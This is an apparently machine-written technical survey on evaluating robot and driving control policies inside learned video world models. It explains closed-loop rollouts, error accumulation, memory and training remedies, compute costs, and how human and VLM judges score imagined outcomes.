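# Generative world models as policy evaluators

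## What does it mean to evaluate a policy inside a learned world model?

A generative world model is a learned simulator. It takes recent observations and a sequence of actions and predicts what would happen next, usually as video. Researchers in robotics and self-driving use these models to test control programs without running them on a physical machine. They let a program act inside the generated video, then judge the result.

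*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) tests robot control programs on tabletop scenes. For example, a two-armed robot faces a table with a brown bar and a lunch bag on it, and the instruction is to put the bar into the bag's top pocket. The engineers have two versions of the control program and want to know which is better. They take one picture from each of the robot's four cameras and feed the pictures to the first version, which outputs about a second of arm movements. A video model, fine-tuned on robot recordings, takes in the pictures and the movements and generates the next stretch of video for all four cameras. The newest frames go back to the control program, which outputs more movements, and the loop runs for eight seconds. The engineers then repeat the process with the second version, starting from the same four pictures. A person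 watches both videos and marks each one a success or a failure, so the engineers can compare the two versions without moving a real robot arm.

One pair of videos is little evidence, so the team tested eight versions of the policy in the world model on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and ran the same combinations on real robots to see whether the results agreed.

### The terms, and the value of a policy

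The policy is the program being tested, and it maps what the robot observes to actions. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes this as $a_t = \pi(o_t, s_t, l)$, where $o_t$ is the camera image at time $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the robot's own body and $l$ is the instruction. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Engineers build these by further training a vision-language model (VLM), a network that reads images and text together, to output motor commands.

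Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, define a world model broadly as a model that assigns probabilities to the states that may come next, given the present state, a planned sequence of actions and an instruction. They exclude models that produce plausible video but whose predictions don't change in the right way when the actions change. This restriction is useful because the term is now applied so widely. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count six kinds of object called world models, including some that never produce an image.

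A rollout is one imagined episode, produced by feeding actions to the world model step by step. The judge scores the rollout and can be a person, a VLM or a scorer trained for the purpose.

The quantity at stake is the policy's value. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, give an episode a score $R$ of 1 if the robot has met its goal $g$ in the final state $s_H$, and 0 if not. The value is the expected score,

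$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(s_H, g)],$$

where the expectation runs over starting scenes and goals, over any randomness in the policy and over the accidents of the physical world. Because the score is 0 or 1, this is simply the policy's probability of success. To estimate it without a robot, Quevedo and colleagues substitute the learned model for the world and a judge $\hat R$ for the true score. Over $N$ rollouts the estimate is an average:

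$$\hat\rho(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat R\big(\hat o^{(i)}_{0:H},\, g_i\big),$$

where $\hat o^{(i)}_{0:H}$ is the video of rollout $i$, from its real first frame to its last generated one.

Suppose the judge passes 52 of 80 rollouts for one version of the program and 44 of 80 for the other, giving estimated success rates of 0.65 and 0.55. If the rollouts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, so the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 rollouts each, which is realistic in a world model, the standard error would fall below 0.02. But more rollouts reduce only random error. If the world model tends to let the bar slide into the pocket after a clumsy grasp (a hallucinated success), or if the judge misreads the last frame, the estimate converges on the wrong success rate, and the small standard error makes it look precise.

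Engineers often only need to know which version of a policy to keep, and the order of the estimates is enough for that. Ma and colleagues therefore use the correlation between success rates in the model and on real robots as their main target. Ranking agreement, how closely the order in the model matches the order on real robots, is a weaker requirement than accurate values.

### Ranking policies and choosing actions

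The lunch-bag test compares whole policies by averaging their results over many scenes. World models can also help choose actions within a single scene. A system called a planner proposes several candidate action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) describes a robot arm facing a red block and a blue block. Before the arm moves, the planner has to choose between pushing the red block, which may then strike the blue one, and grasping the red block to lift it clear.

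Ranking policies and planning both involve comparing imagined futures, but model errors affect them differently. A ranking of policies can be right despite mistakes in single scenes if those mistakes average out. They may not, because each policy steers the robot into different situations. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, a 2026 paper on ranking fixed policies, treats these policy-dependent situations as central to the problem because a model may be accurate where one policy goes and poor where its rival goes. A planner can't rely on averaging over scenes, since it has to correctly order a handful of futures that all start from the same place.

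### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The lunch-bag case is a closed-loop rollout because the policy responds to generated frames. *ProWorld* (2026), a system for testing robot policies, also runs closed-loop. It takes the initial frames from real recordings and uses no recorded video or actions after that. Most tasks in one of its test sets take more than 80 exchanges between policy and model, so the policy responds almost entirely to the model's output.

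Open-loop prediction is easier. The model starts from real observations and follows an action sequence fixed in advance. In its policy comparison, *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) feeds the model action trajectories that policies had already produced, and a VLM judges the resulting videos. This tests whether the model can predict the outcome of given actions, but not what a policy would do next if the video turned out differently. If the bar slips two centimetres in the generated video, the gripper still follows the recorded actions. In a closed loop, the policy sees the slipped bar and may reach again.

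Closed-loop testing shows whether a policy can recover from its mistakes, which matters in practice, but it also demands more of the world model. A small distortion in one frame can lead the policy to take an odd action, and the model must then predict the result of that action from the distorted frame. Yu and colleagues observe that many world models perform well open-loop but degrade sharply closed-loop.

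A policy can also be tested open-loop, without a world model, by comparing its proposed actions with the actions in held-out recordings. According to *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), one team at a 2026 robotics competition found this test useful for spotting overfitting, but it does not capture compounding errors, contact or recovery, and its results do not always track success on the robot.

### Three kinds of prediction

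The question "What would happen if the robot did this?" can mean more than one thing. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish its meanings using the causal theorist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which separates three kinds of prediction, namely prediction based on observation, prediction under intervention, and counterfactual prediction.

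A model trained on recordings of driving can learn the distribution $P(o_{\text{future}} \mid h)$ of what usually follows a history $h$, such as a video of a car approaching an intersection. It can do this without learning how actions affect what happens next. If drivers in the recordings mostly slowed down in this situation, the model predicts that the car will slow down.

Testing a policy requires $P(o_{\text{future}} \mid h, do(a))$, where $do$ means that the action is set from outside, whatever the original driver would have done. This can differ from filtering the recordings for cases where the action was $a$. Suppose drivers braked hard mainly when they had noticed a pedestrian the camera had not yet picked up. A model trained on those recordings would learn that hard braking goes with pedestrians, and might generate one when asked to simulate hard braking on an empty road. Yang and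 colleagues prove that the two distributions are the same under certain conditions, two of which matter most in practice. The recorded history must contain everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome, and the data must include that action after similar histories. Yu and colleagues note that well-instrumented robot tables often meet the first condition, whereas models trained on videos of people generally do not, because the "actions" there are themselves guesses by another program.

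The strict counterfactual concerns one episode that has already happened. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a red car pulled out of a side street just after the shared history ended. What would the camera have recorded if the driver had accelerated instead? The red car would still have pulled out. Yet a world model that receives only the approach and the new acceleration has no evidence that the red car exists, and can generate a perfectly plausible video without it. Pearl's recipe has three steps:

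1. Abduction: infer the hidden circumstances of the episode from everything in the recording, including what came later.
2. Action: replace the action.
3. Prediction: run the same circumstances forward under the new action.

The target is $p(Y_{a'} \mid H, F^{+})$, the distribution of the video under the new action $a'$ given the shared history $H$ and the factual continuation $F^{+}$. Each moment of real driving happens only once, so there is no real video of $a'$ to compare with the prediction. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a driving simulator that can replay the same world under another action, and found that the direct predictions of two world models failed to match the replays.

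Abduction, the step of inferring an episode's hidden circumstances, is trivial when the original episode was generated. *Twin Rollouts* (2026) treats the random numbers behind each generated frame as an explicit input, stores them, and reuses them in a second rollout with different actions. The chance events are then exactly the same in both rollouts, so the second is a true counterfactual about the model's world. For a real recording, the hidden circumstances still have to be inferred, and how far they can be remains an open question.

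Prediction under intervention is enough to estimate a policy's value, because the value formula averages over chance events. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove that strict counterfactuals, averaged over many observed episodes, give back the interventional distribution, provided the model is right. This average doesn't show whether two actions would succeed in the same situations. Suppose two grasps each succeed half the time. If they succeed in the same situations, swapping one for the other changes nothing. If they succeed in opposite situations, swapping them reverses the outcome of every attempt. Yang and colleagues point out that separate predictions for each action, however accurate, cannot distinguish these cases. The distinction also matters in accident investigation, which concerns a particular crash rather than crashes in general.

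Many papers loosely call any action other than the recorded one "counterfactual", along with any prediction for such an action. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that they use the word in its interventional sense.

### Why not run the robot?

Researchers evaluate policies inside a learned world model mostly because testing them on real robots takes so much labour. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluating OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, against its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot setups at three institutions, and over 100 hours of human work. That is about two and a half minutes per trial, and somebody has to be there for every trial to watch the robot, put the objects back and record the result. Tests during development may multiply this work several times over. *R2S-Eval* (2026) measured operator time and found that it grew roughly in line with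 the number of tasks and trials.

Real-robot studies therefore tend to have small samples. According to *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), they typically run fewer than 25 trials per condition and almost always omit confidence intervals. With 25 trials and a success rate near 60%, the standard error on each policy's measured success rate is about ten percentage points, which is too large to distinguish policies that perform similarly.

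Resetting the scene between trials is another difficulty. A fair comparison requires both policies to face the same scene, and *OpenVLA* (2024) used matching initial states for all methods. But a person resetting a block by hand never puts it back in exactly the same place, and Zhou and colleagues add that policies are sensitive to lighting and camera angle. A world model starts every policy from the same image.

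Some tests are too dangerous to stage with real objects, such as checking whether a robot would set a piece of plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor. The Gemini Robotics Team instead edits such hazards into the starting image.

Conventional physics simulators avoid the danger and the resets, but someone has to build them. According to the Gemini Robotics Team, that means creating a digital version of every object, getting its physics right (hard for anything soft), and then making the simulated images look like real camera images, which can take months. Zhou and colleagues note that even with perfect physics equations, engineers cannot measure every friction coefficient and motor delay.

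These are good reasons to want an alternative, but it need not be a world model. Zhou and colleagues automated the real trials instead. They trained one network to recognise success and another to reset the scene, and their robots then ran about 500 episodes a day with around three human interventions. Their system only works for tasks that a robot can undo by itself, but its results come from real physics. A world model still requires robot time. ProWorld's developers first fine-tune it on recordings from the target robot, and they need real success rates for the same policies to check its results.

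### From off-policy evaluation to video models

This problem predates video models. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and reward, researchers have long wanted to estimate a policy's value from data that another policy collected, which they call off-policy evaluation. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) give the usual reason, that running the new policy may be expensive, risky or unethical, and describe two families of methods.

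Importance sampling reweights the recorded episodes. Each episode's weight is the product, over its steps, of the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the old policy's. The estimate is unbiased, but the weights can become very large. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each of ten recorded actions, that episode gets a weight of 1,024. Reweighting also can't account for actions the old policy never took, because the recorded episodes contain no examples of them.

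The other family fits a model of the environment to the data and evaluates the new policy in that model. These estimates vary much less, but they are biased, and Jiang and Li stress that the bias is hard to quantify from the data. Evaluation in a video world model belongs to this family and has the same problem, which is why much of the recent research consists of checks against real trials.

Researchers have also long used learned models to train policies. Jürgen Schmidhuber combined a neural world model with a controller in 1990, and PILCO, a 2011 method, learned to swing up a pendulum using a statistical model of its motion. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber applied the idea to raw pixels and popularized the term "world model". They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a video game where the player dodges fireballs, trained a network to predict what comes next, and then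 trained a small controller entirely inside the network's predictions, which they called a "dream". In the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the 750 needed to solve the task.

The same experiments showed early on that a high score in the dream does not guarantee a high score in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how random the dream was. A controller trained in a nearly deterministic dream, where the monsters failed to shoot, scored 2,086 there but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. The controller that did best in the real game had scored only 918 in its own, noisier dream. The controllers were scored in different dreams, so this was not a ranking by a single evaluator, but choosing the one with the highest dream score would have meant choosing the one that did worst in the real game.

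Video generation then improved enough to produce realistic scenes. GAIA-1 (2023) generated driving video from past video, text and actions, and Drive-WM and Vista followed in 2024. UniSim and IRASim generated similar video of robots and other everyday interactions. Once a model could generate video step by step in response to actions, researchers could have a policy choose each action based on the video generated so far.

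In 2025, Quevedo and colleagues evaluated policies inside a learned world model, in a project they later renamed WorldGym. They argued that because all tasks and policies share one physical world, a single model trained on data from many robots could in principle test any policy on any task. WorldEval had the same goal, and the Gemini Robotics Team's study appeared at the end of that year. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) records that policy evaluation was by then a listed use of general-purpose world models such as DreamDojo for robots and GAIA-3 for driving.

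## How are proposed actions turned into an imagined future?

### One rollout from start to finish

In the lunch-bag test, the four starting pictures come from an overhead camera, a side camera and the cameras on the robot's two wrists. The policy uses them to choose an action chunk, a short sequence of movements for the robot to carry out before the policy reads the cameras again. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a chunk lasts one second and contains 50 commands. The world model turns each chunk into video, and the policy bases its next chunk on the newest frames.

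Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-WORLD*, write this loop as two steps that alternate:

$$a_{t+1:t+H} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, l), \qquad o_{t+1:t+H} \sim W(\cdot \mid o_t, a_{t+1:t+H}).$$

The policy $\pi$ proposes a chunk of $H$ actions, the world model $W$ generates the $H$ observations that follow, and the last of them, $o_{t+H}$, becomes the policy's next input. In one setup, each chunk has 15 actions and lasts about a second, so a ten-second rollout takes about ten rounds.

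In practice the two programs may work with different lengths. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *SC3-Eval*, test policies that clear a table, putting utensils in one bin and rubbish in another. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes 25 actions, which cover 2.5 seconds.
2. The world model takes the first 24 actions and generates 24 frames for each of three cameras.
3. The test program keeps the first 16 frames and discards the other eight.
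4. The policy reads the kept frames and proposes 25 new actions.

A 20-second trial takes 13 rounds. Generating eight extra frames and discarding them helps because the underlying video model, Cosmos3-Nano, learned from 400-frame clips, and objects barely move in a 16-frame clip. When Tseng and colleagues trained their world model on 16-frame blocks instead, the correlation between success rates in the model and on the real robot fell from 0.929 to 0.807.

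Policies usually also read the robot's joint angles, which generated video doesn't supply. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) computes them instead. It starts from the angles recorded on the real robot, adds each movement the policy commands, and uses geometry to calculate where the gripper would be. The policy gets the updated angles and the world model gets the gripper positions. This method assumes that the arm always goes where the policy sends it, so the computed gripper keeps moving even when a real one would jam against the rim of a box.

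RoboWorld's world model never receives the written instruction. This removes one possible cause of hallucinated success, because a video model given the words "put the bar in the pocket" could generate a bar in a pocket whatever the arm did.

### Generating the next frames

Engineers build most of these world models by taking a commercial or open video generator and training it further on robot recordings. The Veo simulator is based on Veo 2, a latent diffusion model. One network, the autoencoder, compresses video frames into a much smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and can expand that array back into pixels. A second network learns to remove random noise that has been mixed into compressed videos. To generate a new video, this second network starts with pure noise and denoises it over several passes, and the autoencoder expands the result into pixels.

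Jeon and colleagues use a simple recipe for the mixing. For a clean compressed frame $x$ and random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_s = s\,\epsilon + (1-s)\,x,$$

where the noise level $s$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network estimates the direction from the clean frame towards the noise, and each generation step moves a little way in the opposite direction. The number of steps matters for cost, since every step is a full pass through a large network. The starting noise also makes each rollout a random sample, so the same policy can succeed in one rollout and fail in another from identical pictures.

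In a closed-loop rollout, the policy chooses its later actions after seeing the earlier frames, so the video has to be generated in stages. An ordinary video generator instead produces the whole clip at once, and later frames influence earlier ones. WorldGym, by Quevedo and colleagues, generates video in blocks. It takes several past frames as context, along with the next few actions, and generates one frame per action. The context window then slides forward to include the new frames. Each frame has its own noise level, so the network can process clean past frames and noisy future frames together.

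Quevedo and colleagues tested different block and context lengths by comparing generated and real video of the same actions, measuring the error in the pixels that show the robot's arm. Error was lower with blocks and contexts of nine frames than with shorter ones, but it rose at 19 frames. Longer blocks keep the motion consistent and need fewer rounds of generation, but a block can't extend past the actions the policy has already chosen.

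The generated camera views also have to agree with each other. If a model generated each view separately, the bar might be in the gripper from above and on the table from the side. The Gemini Robotics Team avoids this by tiling the four camera pictures into one picture and generating that. RoboWorld does the same with three views in a two-by-two grid. Guo and colleagues keep the pictures separate but process them together in one network, and they argue that using several views also reduces hallucination. With a single camera, the gap between a gripper and an object is often hidden, and the generated object may snap into the gripper without contact.

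Guo and colleagues tested this by removing the joint prediction. PSNR, which measures in decibels how closely the generated pixels match a real recording, then fell from 19.2 to 15.9 for the wrist camera. A drop of three decibels means the squared error roughly doubles. Tseng and colleagues train for consistency directly. In a tenth of their training examples, the model receives one camera's video and fills in the others. Without those examples, the correlation between their evaluations and real success rates fell from 0.929 to 0.802.

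### Ways to feed in the actions

An action is typically a handful of numbers. SC3-Eval uses seven: three for the gripper's displacement, three for its rotation and one for its opening. A network that generates images has to learn how those numbers affect the pixels it generates, and there are several ways to supply them.

The simplest way to give the network a proposed action is as raw numbers. Quevedo and colleagues compared this with writing the actions as text and passing them through a small language model, which would let one model handle robots with different controls. In a toy world of moving blocks, the text version worked perfectly with one block but lost precision over longer rollouts with three. Predictions from the raw numbers stayed accurate with three blocks, so they kept the raw numbers for WorldGym.

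Many systems feed the actions in through cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on a separate set of inputs, weighted by relevance. Video generators already use it for text prompts. Guo and colleagues convert the actions into gripper poses and use cross-attention to link each frame to its own pose. When they removed this link, PSNR fell from 23.6 to 21.2 for the external cameras and from 19.2 to 15.7 for the wrist camera. With the link, the model generates distinct futures for movements that differ by only a few centimetres.

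A third approach is to draw the action as an image. Ma and colleagues project the planned gripper positions into the view of the robot's head camera, producing a map that shows where the gripper will be and how it will be oriented. For the wrist cameras, which move with the arms, they use a ray map that stores each pixel's line of sight in the room. The model can take in such a map through a ControlNet, a side network that passes features to the main one. Another option is channel concatenation, which stacks the compressed map onto the noisy video so that each location holds both the image content and the control signal.

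To compare the options, Ma and colleagues tracked the robot arm in generated and real video and scored how well the two paths matched. They also scored how well objects kept their appearance from frame to frame.

| How the actions enter | Trajectory accuracy | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No action input | 0.158 | 0.557 |
| Cross-attention | 0.162 | 0.357 |
| ControlNet-style side network | 0.257 | 0.721 |
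| Channel concatenation | 0.353 | 0.860 |

Cross-attention barely improved on a model that received no actions, while channel concatenation more than doubled the score. The gain from ControlNet to concatenation, the last step in the table, may be partly due to other changes. The concatenation scores are identical to those of the finished small GigaWorld-1 model, which also has a memory and a much larger mix of training data than the version trained only on the company's own robot recordings, whose scores are identical to the ControlNet scores.

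*GeniWorld* (Gu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a more controlled comparison, which kept the same video backbone and varied only the action input, using 2,250 training episodes from a robot simulator. It measured LPIPS, a distance between images that roughly follows human perception, where lower is better. Numerical actions scored 0.377, a drawing of the gripper's path 0.185, and a stick-figure skeleton of the arm 0.180. A full rendering of the moving robot scored best, at 0.094 with a ControlNet-style network and 0.055 with concatenation.

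They then tested the same models on scenes with new backgrounds, objects and layouts. The concatenated rendering still came first, at 0.144, but the ControlNet version fell to last place at 0.416, behind the numerical actions at 0.366. Performance evidently depends on how the drawing enters the network as well as on whether the action is drawn.

Aligning the action with the image probably helps because the network no longer has to learn how positions in the room correspond to positions in each camera's picture, as it must when given only numbers. A projected map provides that correspondence, calculated exactly from the camera's position, and concatenation lines it up with the image from the first denoising step. Ma and colleagues suggest that in cross-attention, by contrast, the many inputs describing appearance and meaning outweigh the few describing the action. Gu and colleagues add that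 a rendering separates the robot's motion from the rest of the scene, which leaves the network to learn how that motion affects the objects.

Guo and colleagues' good results with cross-attention don't necessarily contradict this. Their version ties every frame to its own pose, so the timing of each movement is explicit even though its place in the image isn't. They also trained on about 95,000 recorded trajectories with varied camera positions, which gives a network many chances to learn the geometry. Their approach also has a practical advantage, because projecting an action into an image requires a calibrated camera, and rendering the whole robot also requires a geometric model of it. Guo and colleagues placed two external cameras at random in a new workspace and ran their model there without further training.

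### Why small errors grow

A model can follow actions well for one block and still go wrong over twenty. Jeon and colleagues write the probability of a whole video as a product, with one factor for each frame:

$$p(x^{1:N} \mid x^0, a^{1:N}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x^i \mid x^{0:i-1}, a^i).$$

Each factor predicts a frame $x^i$ from all the earlier frames and the current action. During ordinary training the earlier frames come from real recordings, but in a rollout the model generates them, along with any flaws. The network was trained on little flawed input, so its next frame tends to be worse, and that frame then becomes input too.

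Ma and colleagues measured the decline over 40 seconds. With Stable Video Diffusion, an older open video model, PSNR averaged 14.1 in the first eight seconds, 8.7 in the next eight and 6.9 in the last eight. Squared error therefore increased about fivefold, with most of the increase early on. The PSNR of Wan 2.1, a newer model, fell only from 14.5 to 13.4. But Wan 2.1 declined more on FVD, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real videos (lower is better), going from 197 to 321.

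Short clips can hide such problems. On 10-second rollouts, Guo and colleagues measured an FVD of 138 for IRASim, an earlier world model, and 97 for their own Ctrl-World. When Jeon and colleagues ran both models for 20 seconds on a different set of recordings, IRASim scored 1,607 and Ctrl-World scored 190.

The danger for policy evaluation is greater than even these figures suggest, because success often depends on a tiny part of the picture. Most of the pixels are the same whether or not the gripper holds the bar. If the generated bar drifts one centimetre towards the fingers, a grasp that would have missed in reality may lift it, and everything the robot does next looks competent. A drift in the other direction turns a good grasp into a failure.

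Quevedo and colleagues also show an orange that disappears during a rollout and another object that turns into something else. A policy told to pick up the orange then has nothing to pick up, and a judge may record a failure that was caused by the world model rather than the policy. Jeon and colleagues found that their scenes usually stayed stable until the robot touched something, after which objects sometimes disintegrated or melted into unrecognizable shapes. These errors therefore occur mostly at the moments that decide whether a manipulation task succeeds.

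The policy's reactions can make such errors worse, but they can also compensate for them. Tseng and colleagues compared closed-loop rollouts with open-loop predictions that replayed the real robot's actions. On the table-clearing task, the closed-loop results correlated slightly better with reality (0.984 versus 0.959). They attribute this to the policy's ability to adjust its movements when the generated scene drifts, which a recorded action sequence can't do.

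The closed-loop advantage is too small to rely on, as it rests on four policies with three success rates each. It also reversed on an unfamiliar task, putting the utensils in the rubbish and the rubbish with the utensils, where the correlation was 0.870 in closed loop and 0.962 in open loop. A policy can correct for drift only while the model still simulates the effects of the correction properly.

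### Memory

One way to limit drift is to keep some reliable frames in the model's memory. Ma and colleagues keep the first frame, which is real, in memory for the whole rollout, along with a layered record of later frames. Recent frames preserve the motion, and older ones preserve the scene's layout and the objects' appearance.

Over 40 seconds, Wan 2.1 did far better with this memory than without it. PSNR in the last eight seconds was 17.4 instead of 13.4, and FVD was 98 instead of 321. In the example videos, the memory also stopped the background from jumping.

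It is harder to say how much of this comes from slower drift. The model with memory was already well ahead in the first eight seconds, with an FVD of 35 against 197, before a long memory could have made much difference. Its FVD then nearly tripled, while the plain model's rose by about 60%. Ma and colleagues also report the better results as those of the finished GigaWorld-1, which has image-aligned controls as well as memory. The full system produces much better long rollouts, but these results don't isolate the effect of memory.

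Guo and colleagues did isolate the effect of their model's memory, which consists of seven earlier frames, spaced one or two seconds apart and each labelled with the arm's pose at the time. When the arm returns to an earlier pose, the network can look up what the camera showed there. In one example, the frame at four seconds drew heavily on the frame at zero seconds, when the arm had been in the same position. This is especially useful for wrist cameras, because the table repeatedly leaves and re-enters their view. Without the memory, PSNR over ten-second rollouts fell by 0.5 for the external cameras and 0.3 for the wrist camera. These losses are modest, and much smaller than those from removing the pose input.

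*Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* (2026) describes a related design called dWorldEval. It stores a sparse set of keyframes to fix the overall state of the scene and preserves finer details of contact across camera views. It also converts images, instructions and actions into the same kind of token and processes them in a single network, so the actions are part of the main input.

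No memory can supply information that the real frames never contained. The first frame shows what the orange looked like and where it lay, but once the robot has moved it, only generated frames show its new position. If the model generated the grasp incorrectly, the memory keeps that error.

### Training on imperfect frames

Another remedy is to train the model on its own errors. The obvious method is to have it generate a sequence during training, use that sequence as context, and penalize it when the next frame differs from the real recording. An existing technique, Self Forcing, trains on self-generated video in this way. Jeon and colleagues point out that it is slow, because the model must generate frames one after another at every training step, and that it weakens the link between actions and outcomes.

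The second drawback is that this training can teach the model to hallucinate successes. Suppose a recording shows the gripper closing on a cup, but in the model's own version of the scene the gripper has drifted two centimetres to the left, where it would close on air. If the training target is still the real frame with the cup in the gripper, the model learns that closing on air produces a grasp.

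Jeon and colleagues' alternative, Step Forcing, exposes the model to small errors while keeping it close to the recording. Each training step works like this:

1. Add noise to every real frame, at a level chosen at random from those the model will use when generating.
2. Let the network remove a little of the noise, moving from level $s$ to the next lower level $s'$:

$$\hat{x}_{s'} = x_s - (s - s')\,v_\theta(x_s, s, h, a).$$

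3. Use these partly cleaned frames as context, and have the network predict the clean frames.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the real frames.

In the formula, $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction towards the noise, $h$ is the context of earlier frames and $a$ is the action. The partly cleaned frame contains some of the network's own error but still comes mostly from the recording, so the action still fits the scene. Sometimes the procedure skips the second step and uses the noisy real frame as it is, which Jeon and colleagues call an anchor step. The network processes all frames in parallel, so each training step needs two passes through it. Self Forcing needed about 344 passes per training step in their small test setup.

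That setup used short videos of a robot pushing objects. The models trained on 15-frame clips and generated 30 frames. On the first 15 frames the methods scored almost the same, with an LPIPS (lower is better) of 0.053 for Step Forcing and 0.055 for both Self Forcing and training on real frames alone. On the later 15 frames, Step Forcing scored 0.077, and the other two scored 0.108 and 0.106. Without the anchor steps, the later frames scored 0.333, far worse than with any of the rival methods.

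The effect was smaller on DROID, a large collection of real robot recordings. The full method reached an FVD of 231 for the wrist camera, compared with 259 without the partly cleaned frames and 294 without the real-frame anchors. Removing the anchors did more harm in both settings, which suggests that training with errors helps only if the model also learns what the actions really do.

### Stopping a rollout that has gone wrong

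Some rollouts will drift anyway, and Tseng and colleagues try to catch them. Their network can run in two directions. Given actions, it generates frames, and given frames, it estimates the actions that produced them, which roboticists call inverse dynamics. After generating each block, the test program runs the network backwards and compares the estimated actions $\hat a_i$ with the ones the policy actually chose:

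$$U = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert_2,$$

where $l$ is the number of frames kept. If the policy commanded a move to the left and the generated arm went straight ahead, $U$ is large. Once it exceeds 0.02, a threshold chosen on 30 separate trajectories, the rollout stops.

The correlation with real success rates was 0.929 with this check and 0.871 without it. The biggest drop was on the unfamiliar task with the swapped bins. Learning inverse dynamics also improves the generated video, because the same network has to produce frames from which it can recover the actions. When Tseng and colleagues left inverse dynamics out of training, the correlation fell to 0.842.

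The check has two limitations. The network learned to estimate actions from real frames but is applied here to generated ones, so Tseng and colleagues treat $U$ as a rough indicator and not as a probability of error. More importantly, the check tests only whether the robot moved as commanded, and an action-faithful rollout also needs the objects to behave correctly. A rollout in which the arm follows its commands perfectly but a bar jumps into the gripper could pass.

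Stopping early also affects the score because the program sends the shortened rollout to the judge. A policy whose movements often trigger the check therefore has less time to complete its tasks. If those movements are unusual but effective, its score may be too low.

### Speed and computing cost

Video world models are still slow compared with conventional physics simulators, which can run faster than real time. SC3-Eval takes 2.3 seconds to generate a 24-frame block on one Nvidia GB200, a current data-centre GPU. It keeps only 16 of those frames, which cover 1.6 seconds of robot time, so a 20-second trial takes about 30 seconds to generate.

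RoboWorld runs at 15.3 frames per second, roughly the speed of the recordings it imitates. It needs only four denoising steps per frame, and it stores its intermediate calculations for past frames instead of repeating them. Ctrl-World can't reuse calculations this way because earlier frames within a block depend on later ones. With the same four steps, it reaches 5.7 frames per second.

Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies in 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each. This took about 100 hours on an H100, an older Nvidia GPU, or about 86 seconds per rollout, including the time the policies took to choose their actions. Zhou and colleagues reported two and a half minutes of human work per real trial for OpenVLA. At that rate, 4,186 real trials would have taken about 174 hours of human work. The GPU work is also easier to divide, since a hundred GPUs could finish it in about an hour.

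Much of the recent gain in speed comes from using fewer denoising steps, and good action inputs make this easier. Gu and colleagues made GeniWorld about ten times faster by reducing the number of steps. FVD worsened by only about 2% with rendered actions, but by 22% with numerical ones, because the rendering specifies where the robot should be and the network has less to predict. Ma and colleagues report a speed-up of as much as 36 times for GigaWorld-1. Faster attention alone gave a factor of about 1.3. The rest came from training the model to generate in six steps and from splitting the work across several GPUs, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the hardware needed.

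Training takes more compute than running the tests. Quevedo and colleagues trained WorldGym on two A100 GPUs in five days, and Guo and colleagues used 16 H100s for two to three days. Training SC3-Eval took about 2.2 days on 32 GB200s, or roughly 1,700 GPU-hours. It also required 381 hours of robot recordings from a single workspace, which would take one robot 16 days of nonstop operation to produce.

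## How does the judge compare imagined futures?

Once the world model has produced a rollout, a judge has to decide what it shows. In the lunch-bag test, a person watched the videos and marked each one as a success or a failure. Jeon and colleagues used a VLM instead, because watching their 4,186 half-minute rollouts would take one person about 35 hours.

Judges differ in what they take in and what they return:

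| Judge | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | One or two videos and the instruction | A pass or fail, a grade or a preference |
| VLM asked about success | Sampled frames and the instruction | Yes or no, usually with a reason |
| VLM with a rubric | Sampled frames, the instruction and a scoring guide | A progress score |
| Trained scorer | Video, often with the instruction | A score learned from labelled examples |
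| Pairwise judge | Two videos that start from the same scene | The better video, or a tie |
| Uncertainty score | Several predictions for the same actions | A number that rises as the predictions agree |

Researchers check most automated judges against people. Ma and colleagues had three annotators score every rollout, and a senior annotator spot-checked their work. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) instead showed raters simulated videos of two policies starting from the same scene, without revealing which policy was which. Raters chose the better policy or declared a tie, and had to write down a reason, which made their answers more accurate.

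### Asking whether the task succeeded

Quevedo and colleagues give GPT-4o, a general-purpose VLM from OpenAI, a set of frames from the rollout and a description of the task. The VLM explains its reasoning and then answers yes or no. Because the videos are only 256 pixels wide, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore object identity where necessary, so putting any object in the basket can count as success. This keeps the VLM from failing good rollouts because the images are blurry, but it can also pass a policy that picks up the wrong object. Jeon and colleagues saw one of their policies make this mistake both on the real robot and in the world model.

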